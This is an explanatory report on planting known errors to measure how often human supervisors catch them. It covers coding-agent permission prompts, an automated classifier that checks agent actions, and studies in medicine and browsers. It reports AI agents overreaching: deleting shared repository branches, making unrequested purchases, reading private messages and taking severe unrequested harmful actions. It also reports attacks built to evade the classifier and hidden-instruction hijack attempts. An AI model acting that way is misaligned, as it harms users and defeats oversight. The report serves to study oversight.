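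## Planting known errors to measure how many users catch

Testers can measure a catch rate directly by inserting known, harmless errors, called *planted errors*. If they plant 200 errors of one kind and users catch 60, the catch rate for that kind is 30%.

Airports already do this with baggage screeners. A system called *threat image projection* adds pre-recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to scans of passengers' bags, and records whether the screener reports them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a catch rate of 88% at one European airport. At many airports, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

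### Choosing realistic errors

Records of past incidents are a good source of errors to plant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's log of mistakes made by its own AI agents. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. Errors that testers invent are often easier to spot than real ones. When 51 screeners rated a sample of the airport's planted images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it, and others showed a threat that seemed to pass through another object. The unrealistic share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for those added to bags.

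Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the catch rate for planted images probably overstates the rate for real threats. The unrealistic images, 34 in every 100, could have inflated the 88% catch rate by at most about six points. If screeners caught all 34, they must have caught 54 of the other 66, or 82%. Real threats may still be better hidden than those in the realistic images.

Testers also have to decide whether to plant omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI-written legal drafts, notes that a lawyer can look up an invented citation, but nothing in the draft points to a missing precedent. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing tools. The best tool caught 71, and the seven errors that every tool missed were all deletions. Human reviewers who see only the finished text also have difficulty noticing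 what has been left out.

The mix of errors can therefore change the measured catch rate. Suppose users catch 60% of insertions and 10% of omissions. A test with 90 insertions and 10 omissions would give a catch rate of 55%, but one with 50 of each would give 35%. Testers should report the two rates separately.

### Inserting them harmlessly, rarely and without warning

The safest way to plant an error is to change only what the user sees. A tester can alter the text of a request without altering the action, or stop a faulty draft from being sent. Tests of driver assistance need a simulator or a test track. Nobody should plant a false low-glucose alarm on a real patient's device, because the patient might eat or change an insulin dose in response. Showing recorded readings to volunteers is safer.

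Planted errors also have to be rare, because people miss more errors when errors are uncommon. If one action in 1,000 is normally wrong and testers plant an error in every fiftieth, users will meet about 20 times as many errors as usual and will probably become more alert. Airports want this effect, because they use the images partly to keep screeners alert. But testers who want to measure ordinary behaviour should give many people one planted error each rather than give a few people many.

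Participants should agree to be in a study without knowing which behaviour the testers are recording. Nothing else should give the planted error away. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked nine screeners whether a noise or a short delay ever accompanied a planted image, and all nine said no. Testers should explain the planted error afterwards, but anything they measure after that no longer describes ordinary use.

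For each planted error, testers should record whether the user noticed it, objected for the right reason and corrected it in time. They should also record how often the same user overrides correct outputs, preferably including some that look unusual but are harmless, such as a command that deletes a temporary folder. Otherwise a user who rejects anything unfamiliar will look like a careful supervisor. Litvak's test of AI tools has this weakness because it didn't measure false positives.

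### How many plants are enough

A catch rate from a sample needs a margin of error. If users catch a share *p* of *n* planted errors, the usual 95% interval is:

*p* ± 1.96·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The table compares a study with 1,053 plants to an invented one with 50 and a similar catch rate.

| Plants | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,053 | 143 | 13.6% | 11.5% to 15.7% |
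| 50 | 7 | 14% | 4% to 24% |

The smaller study's results are consistent with users catching anywhere from one error in 25 to nearly one in four. This range narrows with the square root of the number of planted errors, so planting 21 times as many makes it about 4.6 times narrower. To estimate the catch rate to within five percentage points, testers need about 185 planted errors if the rate is near 14%, and about 385 if it is near 50%.

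The formula works badly for small samples and extreme results. If users catch none of 50 planted errors, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the catch rate is known exactly. A common rule for that case puts the upper limit at about 3/*n*, or 6%. The Wilson interval, a more reliable formula that most statistics software includes, gives 7% to 26% for seven catches out of 50.

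Both formulas assume that the plants are independent, but one person's responses tend to resemble each other. With *m* plants per person and a correlation of *ρ* between one person's responses, *n* plants provide only as much information as this many independent ones:

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)·*ρ*]

If 100 people get ten planted errors each and *ρ* is 0.3, the 1,000 planted errors provide as much information as about 270 independent ones. The interval also covers only chance variation, so it doesn't widen when the planted errors are unrealistic or the participants differ from the product's real users.

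### One dangerous command among 1,053 testers

The 1,053 plants in the table come from a study of *permission prompts*, in which an AI agent asks the user to approve or reject one action before taking it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, edits files and runs commands for a programmer.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with the agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one ordinary permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it caused no damage.

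Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command and 910 approved it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

Habituation would produce that decline, but Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or whether the command appeared at a random time. Without random timing, people who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 of them and so end up in the later group.

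The article also doesn't report the testers' false override rate, the share of harmless prompts they rejected. A rate of 3% would put their sensitivity (*d′*) at about 0.8, which is poor but better than chance, while a rate of 14% would mean they couldn't tell dangerous commands from safe ones at all. Without this rate, it is also unclear whether testers became worse at spotting danger over a session or just more willing to approve everything.

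Because each tester got only one planted error, the study can't show whether every tester would catch about one dangerous command in seven or one tester in seven would catch them all. In the second case, a company could assign risky work to the careful minority.

The setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers were paid to work on code that wasn't theirs and may have assumed that nothing could go wrong in the test environment, so they had less reason to read the prompt than a developer whose own database is at risk. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, while real mistakes are often less obvious.

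A low catch rate among people also helps Anthropic justify its product, since the article announces that an automated check will replace most permission prompts by default. The article gives no examples of the planted commands, so readers can't judge how recognisable the danger was.

For these reasons, 13.6% isn't a reliable estimate of the share of dangerous commands that developers would catch in their own projects. But even if they caught three times that share, they would still miss about 59%.

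### What approvals in real use add

The same article reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many users click through reflexively. The figure alone is weak evidence of that, because most prompts are for safe, routine commands. Even a user who caught every dangerous command could approve 97% of prompts.

Anthropic's article on how it built the automated check gave an earlier approval figure of 93%, so the rejection rate has fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, the agent may have improved, or the mix of prompts may have changed.

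Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything the agent proposes. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely than individual commands. That may be right, but rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes, and a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a command to list some files. It would be fairer to plant the same error, such as deleting the wrong folder, in both a plan and a command, and compare how often users catch it.

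Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point used a mode that skips prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. About half of active users of the command-line version have written standing permission rules. The 97% covers only the prompts that still appear. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions and users caught 13.6% of those that triggered a prompt, the overall catch rate at this step would fall to about 10%, because a quarter of sessions would have no prompts.

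Some serious errors get past manual approval. Anthropic used an AI model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable in severity to deleting rows from a live database. This isn't a miss rate, because flagged sessions are unusual and the figure excludes harmful actions that users stopped.

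### Silent defects in finished code

Reviewing finished work takes longer than judging a single command in a permission prompt, and it allows more kinds of checking. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who used an AI agent to write short Python programs. Each person did six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct; in two, it had a *silent defect* that passed the automatic checks; and in two, it visibly failed the checks.

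| Agent's code | Tasks with a result | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72 | None to catch; false alarms not reported |
| Silent defect | 71 | 28 (39%) |
| Visible failure | 71 | "Readily identified"; no rate given |

The contrast between the last two rows comes partly from the experiment's design. When code failed the checks, a comment explained the problem, and participants couldn't finish the task until the checks passed. They had no such help with the silent defects, though they were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

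Participants were nearly as confident when they missed a silent defect as when they caught one. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 for defects they caught and 4.12 for those they missed. In the three tasks they did after seeing their results, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Asking users whether they were sure would therefore have identified few of the misses.

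Activity was no better as a guide. In 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory checks:

- In 23 tasks the checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work.
- In 40 tasks they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the defect.
- In five of those 35 tasks they misread the evidence. They recognised the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26.

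The remaining two of the 28 successes came about in other ways. A log that counted any extra check as oversight would have put the rate at 92%. Many working developers may rely on similarly weak evidence. Dhanorkar (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code is correct.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. This doesn't prove that slower reviewers catch more, because repairing a defect also takes time. Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners caught 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

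The 39% catch rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants caught nine of 12 in a billing task, where the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. They caught one of 12 in a timetable task, where the code merged classes that ran back to back. The usual formula gives an interval of 28% to 51%, but a different set of defects could easily have produced a rate outside that range.

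The experiment also shows that a test can quickly change the behaviour it measures. The catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. That last figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. The first-round rate is the better guide to ordinary use, but even that may be too high because two-thirds of the tasks contained an error.

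### Errors in mammogram ratings, web research and medical notes

People miss errors in AI advice outside programming as well. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong.

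Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These figures may not carry over to a clinic, because the readers were in an experiment and 30% of the suggestions were wrong, which would be a high error rate for a working product.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve employees of a large technology company each judge eight answers from an agent that searches the web. Half of the answers were wrong. For these, the researchers selected real mistakes the agent had made, which avoids the problem of unrealistic planted errors. Participants saw half of the answers in the agent's usual display and half in a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

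Both experiments provide enough information to work out a catch rate and a false override rate:

| Who reviewed what | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | At least 20% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | At least 25% | 19% |
| Very experienced radiologists | At least 46% | 18% |
| Web agent's answers, usual display | 54% (13 of 24) | 8% (2 of 24) |
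| Web agent's answers, new display | 54% (13 of 24) | 0% (0 of 24) |

The radiologists' catch rates are minimums because they exclude any cases where a reader rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong rating. The inexperienced group may have been barely more likely to reject a wrong suggestion than a right one.

With the new display, overall accuracy in judging the web agent's answers rose from 73% to 77%, but all of the gain came from fewer false overrides. Participants missed 11 errors with each display, and their average confidence on those missed errors rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. There were only 24 wrong answers per display, too few to rule out a substantial difference in catch rates.

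Users who notice an error don't always correct it. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people asked the agent to compare ticket prices for an aquarium. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of those three arrived at the right answer.

Most of the available figures on AI-drafted replies to patients are about editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In real clinics, staff used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending. An editing rate doesn't show how many errors staff catch, because shortening a greeting counts the same as removing a wrong dose. A hospital could measure the catch rate by planting wrong doses in drafts to simulated patients and counting how many the doctors remove.

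*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* comes closer to measuring a catch rate. Six emergency doctors edited notes that an AI system had drafted, and an audit of 50 drafts found one that described a splint and a dressing the patient never received. Five of the six doctors removed the false details, and the least experienced one left them in. The catch rate was therefore 83%, but because it rests on six reviews of one error, the Wilson interval runs from 44% to 97%.

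The auditors also found six omissions in the drafts. When the doctors wrote notes on the same cases by hand, they left out the same items 21 times out of 36. An omission that most doctors would make themselves may not be an error, so testers should agree beforehand on what a complete note must contain.

### Do interruptions show that users are catching errors?

Users can supervise an agent by answering permission prompts, or by letting it work and interrupting when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more hopeful picture of the second approach. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, stopping the agent in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.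 A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign of active monitoring. Users who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more often, so the data are evidence against the idea that automatic approval always means neglect.

They don't show that users catch more errors, though. Someone who approves each action can reject a bad one at the prompt, while someone who approves automatically can only interrupt. Part of the rise may therefore come from people switching from rejecting actions to interrupting them. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

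In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when users had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% applied to experienced users, they would be interrupting to give context or corrections in about 3% of turns. Only some of those interruptions would be responses to errors, and nobody knows how many errors users missed.

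The experienced group is also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. These users may have worked differently from the start, so the figures don't necessarily show how ordinary users will behave with more practice.

Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic also presents this fall as a good sign, and it may well be, since a better agent needs less correction. But if both a rise and a fall in interventions can be good news, the count can't measure oversight unless we also know how many errors the agent made.

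Timing also matters, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and a command that deletes files can finish before anyone reaches the stop key. Interrupting after that may prevent further damage, but it is too late to stop the deletion.

Testers could plant a harmless but visible mistake partway through an automatically approved session, such as a message that the agent is about to edit the wrong project, and record how many users stop the agent before the edit would have run. Comparing new and experienced users on the same planted errors would show whether the extra interruptions come with a higher catch rate.

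## Changing the design and testing again

Once a company knows what share of errors its users catch, it can change the product and run the same test again. Few published comparisons of designs measure that share. Most record whether people accepted more alerts or clicked through fewer warnings, which doesn't show whether they caught more errors.

### Fewer alerts, or alerts for someone else

Hospitals have tried several remedies for ignored drug alerts. *Tiering* ranks alerts by risk, often so that only the serious ones interrupt the doctor. Shortcuts let the doctor correct a dose within the alert, and some software requires the doctor to give a reason for overriding an alert before it will close. *Role tailoring* sends certain alerts to a pharmacist, who drops the irrelevant ones and contacts the doctor about the rest.

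*Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles on such designs. In the 22 studies that searched patients' records for later prescription changes, doctors accepted an average of 38.7% of the advice in interrupting pop-ups and 61.6% of the advice given in other ways. Role tailoring was the only alternative that appeared to help. Tiering, shortcuts and mandatory reasons made no clear difference.

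The evidence is thin. Only seven of the 22 studies tested an alternative to pop-ups, and four of those used pharmacists for alerts in areas such as antibiotics and kidney dosing. The reviewers compared individual features by looking at a chart, without a statistical test. They also measured acceptance, so a doctor who followed bad advice counted as a success.

Much of the pharmacists' advantage may come from filtering. In *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*, pharmacists screened 3,612 technically valid alerts and made 1,070 recommendations to doctors, who accepted 699. That is 65% of the recommendations but 19% of the alerts. A hospital that compared the 65% with its old acceptance rate for pop-ups would be changing the denominator from alerts to recommendations, as well as changing the design. It would also have to pay pharmacists to read the 2,542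 alerts that didn't lead to a recommendation.

Rewriting a bad rule may be safer than deleting it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts that a teaching hospital's software classed as very severe. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them, and pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Nearly half of all the alerts concerned one combination of blood thinners. Narrowing that rule could remove up to half of the alerts, while deleting it would also remove any that were needed.

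A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested what happens when doctors see only alerts about drug combinations that are dangerous in intensive care. AONL, an American association of nurse leaders, reports in *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* that staff gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations. This is better evidence than a count of clicks because it measures which drugs patients received. But only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so the result combines the effects of removing useless alerts and introducing useful ones.

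Hospitals can also keep an alert but stop it from interrupting. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* notes that every study of non-interrupting alerts it reviewed had positive results, but none was a randomised trial. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that staff responded much more to interrupting alerts. As a compromise, it proposes keeping the interruption but limiting how often it repeats, for instance to two or three times per visit.

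### When the rate changes and behaviour doesn't

Two redesigns show that a response rate can be misleading. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* describes a model that personalised shingles vaccination reminders. The researchers switched it on and off over six weeks. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* compares the 19 weeks before one alert's format changed with the 19 weeks after.

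| | Alerts | Responses | Responses per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shingles reminder, model off | 6,124 a week | 1,162 a week | 19 |
| Shingles reminder, model on | 3,541 a week | 1,118 a week | 32 |
| Other alert, old format | 1.12 per patient | 0.67 per patient | 60 |
| Other alert, new format | 4.92 per patient | 0.67 per patient | 14 |

Clinicians did about as much as before under both the shingles model and the new format. The response rate rose sharply with the model because there were fewer alerts, and fell sharply with the new format because there were more. The shingles model was still worthwhile if it spared staff 2,600 interruptions a week without harming patients. Vaccine orders fell only from 331 to 326 a week, but three weeks in each condition is too short to rule out a larger drop.

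The counting method can have a similar effect. Hussain and colleagues found three studies that had measured acceptance both by counting only clicks inside the alert and by also searching the record for later corrections. Including the later corrections made the rates about twice as high on average (for example, 47% instead of 18%). A hospital that switched methods between two rounds of testing could double its measured acceptance rate without changing the software.

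### A forced stop that worked too well

A *hard stop* prevents the doctor from going ahead. Researchers in Philadelphia tested a nearly hard stop in a randomised trial of 1,981 clinicians that began in August 2006. The alert appeared when someone ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. The desired response was not reordering the drug within ten minutes. Penn Medicine reports that clinicians responded this way to 57.2% of the new alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group.

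After six months, the university's review board ended the trial because four patients in the hard-stop group had been given a drug they needed too late. None was harmed. The group had 194 alerts and 111 desired responses, about 85 more than the control group's rate would have produced. That is one delayed treatment for about every 21 extra desired responses. Whether the extra responses justified the delays depends on how many of those 85 prescriptions would have caused serious bleeding, which a count of reorders doesn't measure.

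The measure of success also hid the problem, because it counted a clinician giving up on an order as a desired response even when the patient needed the drug. Anyone who tests a control that is hard to override should track cases where overriding would have been right, and decide before the test starts how much harm would be enough to stop it.

### Browser warnings

Web browsers warn users when they can't verify a site's identity. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings that people saw during ordinary use of Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about unverified sites but only 33.0% of Firefox's. Users of both browsers heeded most warnings about malware and phishing, clicking through fewer than a quarter.

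The browsers differed in more than the design of the warning page. Firefox usually remembered when a user had accepted a site, while Chrome showed the warning again, so Chrome's total included more repeat warnings for sites that people already trusted. *Experimenting at Scale with Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt et al., 2014) reports that showing some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning closed only part of the gap between the browsers' override rates.

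Google's researchers later rewrote the warning in plainer language and made the safe choice the most prominent button. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reports that the share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points. But people still didn't understand the warning well, which suggests that the prominent button had more effect than the explanation.

The new page probably changed users' criterion for proceeding more than their ability to recognise danger. Many of these warnings are caused by badly configured sites rather than attacks, so a design that turns more people back also keeps more of them from harmless pages. That may be acceptable for a browser, but if an AI agent showed a similar page before every command, users would stop a lot of useful work.

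### Steering without switching the system off

Drivers may correct an assistance system more readily if the correction doesn't switch it off. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,260 American owners of cars with partial driving automation. The Ford and Nissan systems keep centring the car while the driver steers within the lane. At the time, steering switched off lane centring in the Tesla and General Motors systems.

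Each owner watched videos of a car from the same manufacturer. In the most hazardous one, the car approached a pickup truck whose trailer was swerving in and out of the next lane. Owners of the systems that stay on were 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane, and 48% less likely to say they would keep both hands off the wheel. On an empty road, the two groups gave almost the same answers about where they would keep their hands.

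The 48% sounds larger than it is, because few people in any group would have kept their hands off:

| | Stays on while the driver steers | Switches off |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-free driving allowed on some roads | Ford: 7% | GM: 11% |
| Hands required on the wheel | Nissan: 3% | Tesla: 9% |

The difference appears in both rows, so it doesn't come only from comparing hands-free systems with the others. But people chose their own cars, and those who like to steer may have preferred certain makes. The survey also measured what people said they would do, not how they drove.

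IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) suggests that drivers hesitate to steer when they would have to switch the system back on each time. This is plausible, but most Tesla and GM owners believed their systems stayed on when they steered, so any reluctance would have to come from habit rather than from knowing how the system works. A field trial could test this by lending the same drivers cars with software that stays on when they steer and cars with software that switches off, in random order.

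The trial would need a new way to count overrides. If lane centring stays on during a small steering correction, a log of switch-offs would show fewer takeovers even if drivers corrected the car more often. The evaluator should count steering inputs above the same force threshold in both designs.

### Personalised thermostat events

Demand response programmes usually raise the setpoint by the same amount in every home. *Impact analysis of personalized thermostat demand response* considers basing the change on a model of each household's comfort instead. It uses more than 151,000 interactions with ecobee thermostats to predict how this would affect overrides, energy savings and reliability. The analysis is preliminary and is not a field test. People may behave differently once a utility adjusts the temperature according to their past complaints.

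Personalisation could easily lower the override rate through smaller temperature changes. Suppose a utility raises the setpoint by 4°F in 100 homes for three hours, each home saves one kilowatt while the change lasts, and 20 homes override halfway through. The total saving is 270 kilowatt-hours. The utility then limits the change to 1°F in the 40 homes most sensitive to heat, which cuts the saving in each of those homes to a quarter of a kilowatt, and nobody overrides. The override rate falls from 20% to zero, but the total saving also falls, to 210 kilowatt-hours.

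The utility could make up the loss by asking more of households that don't mind the heat. To test this, it would have to randomly assign households to uniform or personalised changes during the same events and compare energy savings as well as overrides.

### Rules written in advance for an AI agent

Users of AI agents can also write their preferences as rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day of email, travel and purchases. The tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

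One group approved or rejected every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions run and asked the user about the rest. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
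| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts the user approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than those with the automated reviewer. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The other two groups didn't block more simply by refusing everything, since 94.1% and 96.9% of required actions still went ahead.

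The main weakness was in the users' approvals rather than in their rules. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent prompted them. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, users had approved 133 when the agent asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. If these users had approved only 40.3% of overreach prompts, as the people who reviewed every action did, the group would have blocked about 61% of overreach, roughly the same as the first group.

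Yan's data can't explain why this group approved more. People who had written rules may have assumed that they had already made the important decisions, but nobody asked them. Some of the group joined after random assignment had ended, when Yan recruited extra people for the standing rules only. That doesn't seem to explain the result, because the gap with the first group was even larger, at 25 points, among the participants Yan recruited before then.

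The automated reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to the user and could not block any itself, so the 53.9% is again the users' catch rate, not the reviewer's. Seven of the ten prompts users saw were about overreach, yet they approved nearly half of those. Showing users fewer and more relevant prompts did not make them reject more of the unwanted actions.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Depending on the group, 84% to 100% of users let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. People with standing rules also approved 24 of 56 actions that they had said before the task the assistant should never take, which is clearer evidence of lapses. No real money or data was at stake, which may have made participants more permissive. But more than a third of all the actions were overreach, which may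 have made them more vigilant, since people usually catch more errors when errors are common.

Users in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference. Yan suggests showing people examples of what an "ask" rule will send back to them, proposing narrower rules based on their past decisions, and adding a short countdown during which they can cancel a reversible action. No one has yet run a similar test of any of these ideas.

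### From approving every action to automated review

Coding agents moved towards automated review in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the agent had by default requested approval for every command and file change. Anthropic introduced automated review as an option in March and made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review.

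In Claude Code, a separate AI classifier checks each action before it runs. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product goes back to asking the user to approve each action.

The best argument for the change comes from Anthropic's test with planted commands. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while the paid testers caught 13.6%. The classifier also did no worse late in a session. Of the 116 commands it allowed, the testers rejected only six. Using both checks on every command would therefore have stopped 943, raising the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

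Manual approval also did little to protect many users. By June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had written permission rules broad enough to let the agent run almost any code without asking. Automated review suspends those rules, so the new default gives these users a check they effectively didn't have before.

One objection is that Anthropic's article doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocks. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, had at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, but without a review of those blocks, nobody can tell how many were correct. Another objection is that the planted commands were clearly dangerous. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had designed to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Yan cites another test in which automated permission systems let some unauthorised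 actions through when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

Evidence from real sessions favours automated review but is weaker. Of the sessions Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 2.4% of those with automated review and 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe, unrequested harmful action. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The figures also don't show how often sessions in each mode were flagged.

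In a further test, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack the agent with hidden instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with automated review. Only 0.09% succeeded even with all permission checks switched off, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice works only if people recognise such a change in time, and the product now gives them fewer reasons to watch. The planted-command test can't show how well they would recognise one, because its testers saw a prompt for every action. An evaluator should repeat the test with people who have used automated review for several months and receive only an occasional prompt.

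### Repeating the measurement

The definitions of an occasion, an error and an override have to stay the same in both rounds. Automated review makes this difficult, because most of the prompts disappear. Comparing approvals per prompt would mean comparing all commands in one round with only the few that still reach the user in the other. The evaluator can instead use the number of dangerous commands the agent attempts as the denominator in both rounds, as long as the results show separately how many the software stopped and how many the user stopped.

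The planted errors must also be equally hard to spot in both rounds, but the same person shouldn't see the same error twice. In the experiment on silent defects, the catch rate nearly doubled once participants had seen their first results, although the design hadn't changed. Testers can recruit new people for the second round, or divide the errors into two matched sets and randomise which set each person gets first. Assigning users at random to the old and new designs at the same time is better still, because a software update or a hot summer then affects both groups.

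Small studies will miss all but the largest improvements. If each person gets one planted error and users catch 14% with the old design, testers need about 130 people per design for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 28%. For the same chance of detecting a rise to 20%, they need about 610 per design.

A new warning also attracts attention partly because it is new. In Los Angeles, responses to the depression alert took many months to decline after other alerts multiplied, so a test in the first week after a redesign can't show the lasting effect. Testers could measure the catch rate after a week, a month and six months, with different users each time, and continue until the rate levels off. A thermostat programme with 15 events a summer needs at least one full summer of testing. Testers also need separate figures for people who joined after the change, because they have no habits from the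 old design.

Before the second round, the company should write down what would count as success, such as a catch rate at least ten points higher with no more than one extra false override per 100 correct actions. It should also set a limit on harms such as late treatments, lost energy savings or blocked work. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* similarly advises managers to monitor response times and later safety outcomes instead of relying on a single override rate. A lower override rate shouldn't be the target, because the rate will fall if a redesign removes pointless alerts, but also if users stop reading the alerts or can no longer find the button.

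## Deciding how far to rely on users to catch errors

After testing its users, changing the design and testing again, a company still has to decide how far to rely on users to catch errors, which depends partly on its other safeguards. If software also checks for errors, the user's catch rate overstates what the user contributes, because the software would have stopped many of the same errors anyway.

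### What the user adds to an automated check

The study in which paid testers saw one planted dangerous command each makes it possible to calculate that contribution, because Anthropic ran its automated check on the same commands. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers rejected six that the check allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
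|---|---|---|---|
| **Check blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Check allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Let *a* be the share of errors that the automated check catches, and *u* the share of the check's misses that the user catches. Then:

combined catch rate = *a* + (1 − *a*)·*u*

Here *a* is 89.0% (937 of 1,053) and *u* is 5.2% (6 of 116), so the testers raised the catch rate by only about 0.6 percentage points.

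If the testers' misses had been independent of the check's, then at their overall catch rate of 13.6% they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, adding 1.5 points. They caught fewer, and if the commands were all different, chance alone would produce a shortfall that large less than one time in a hundred. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so one or two difficult ones, repeated, might account for much of the gap.

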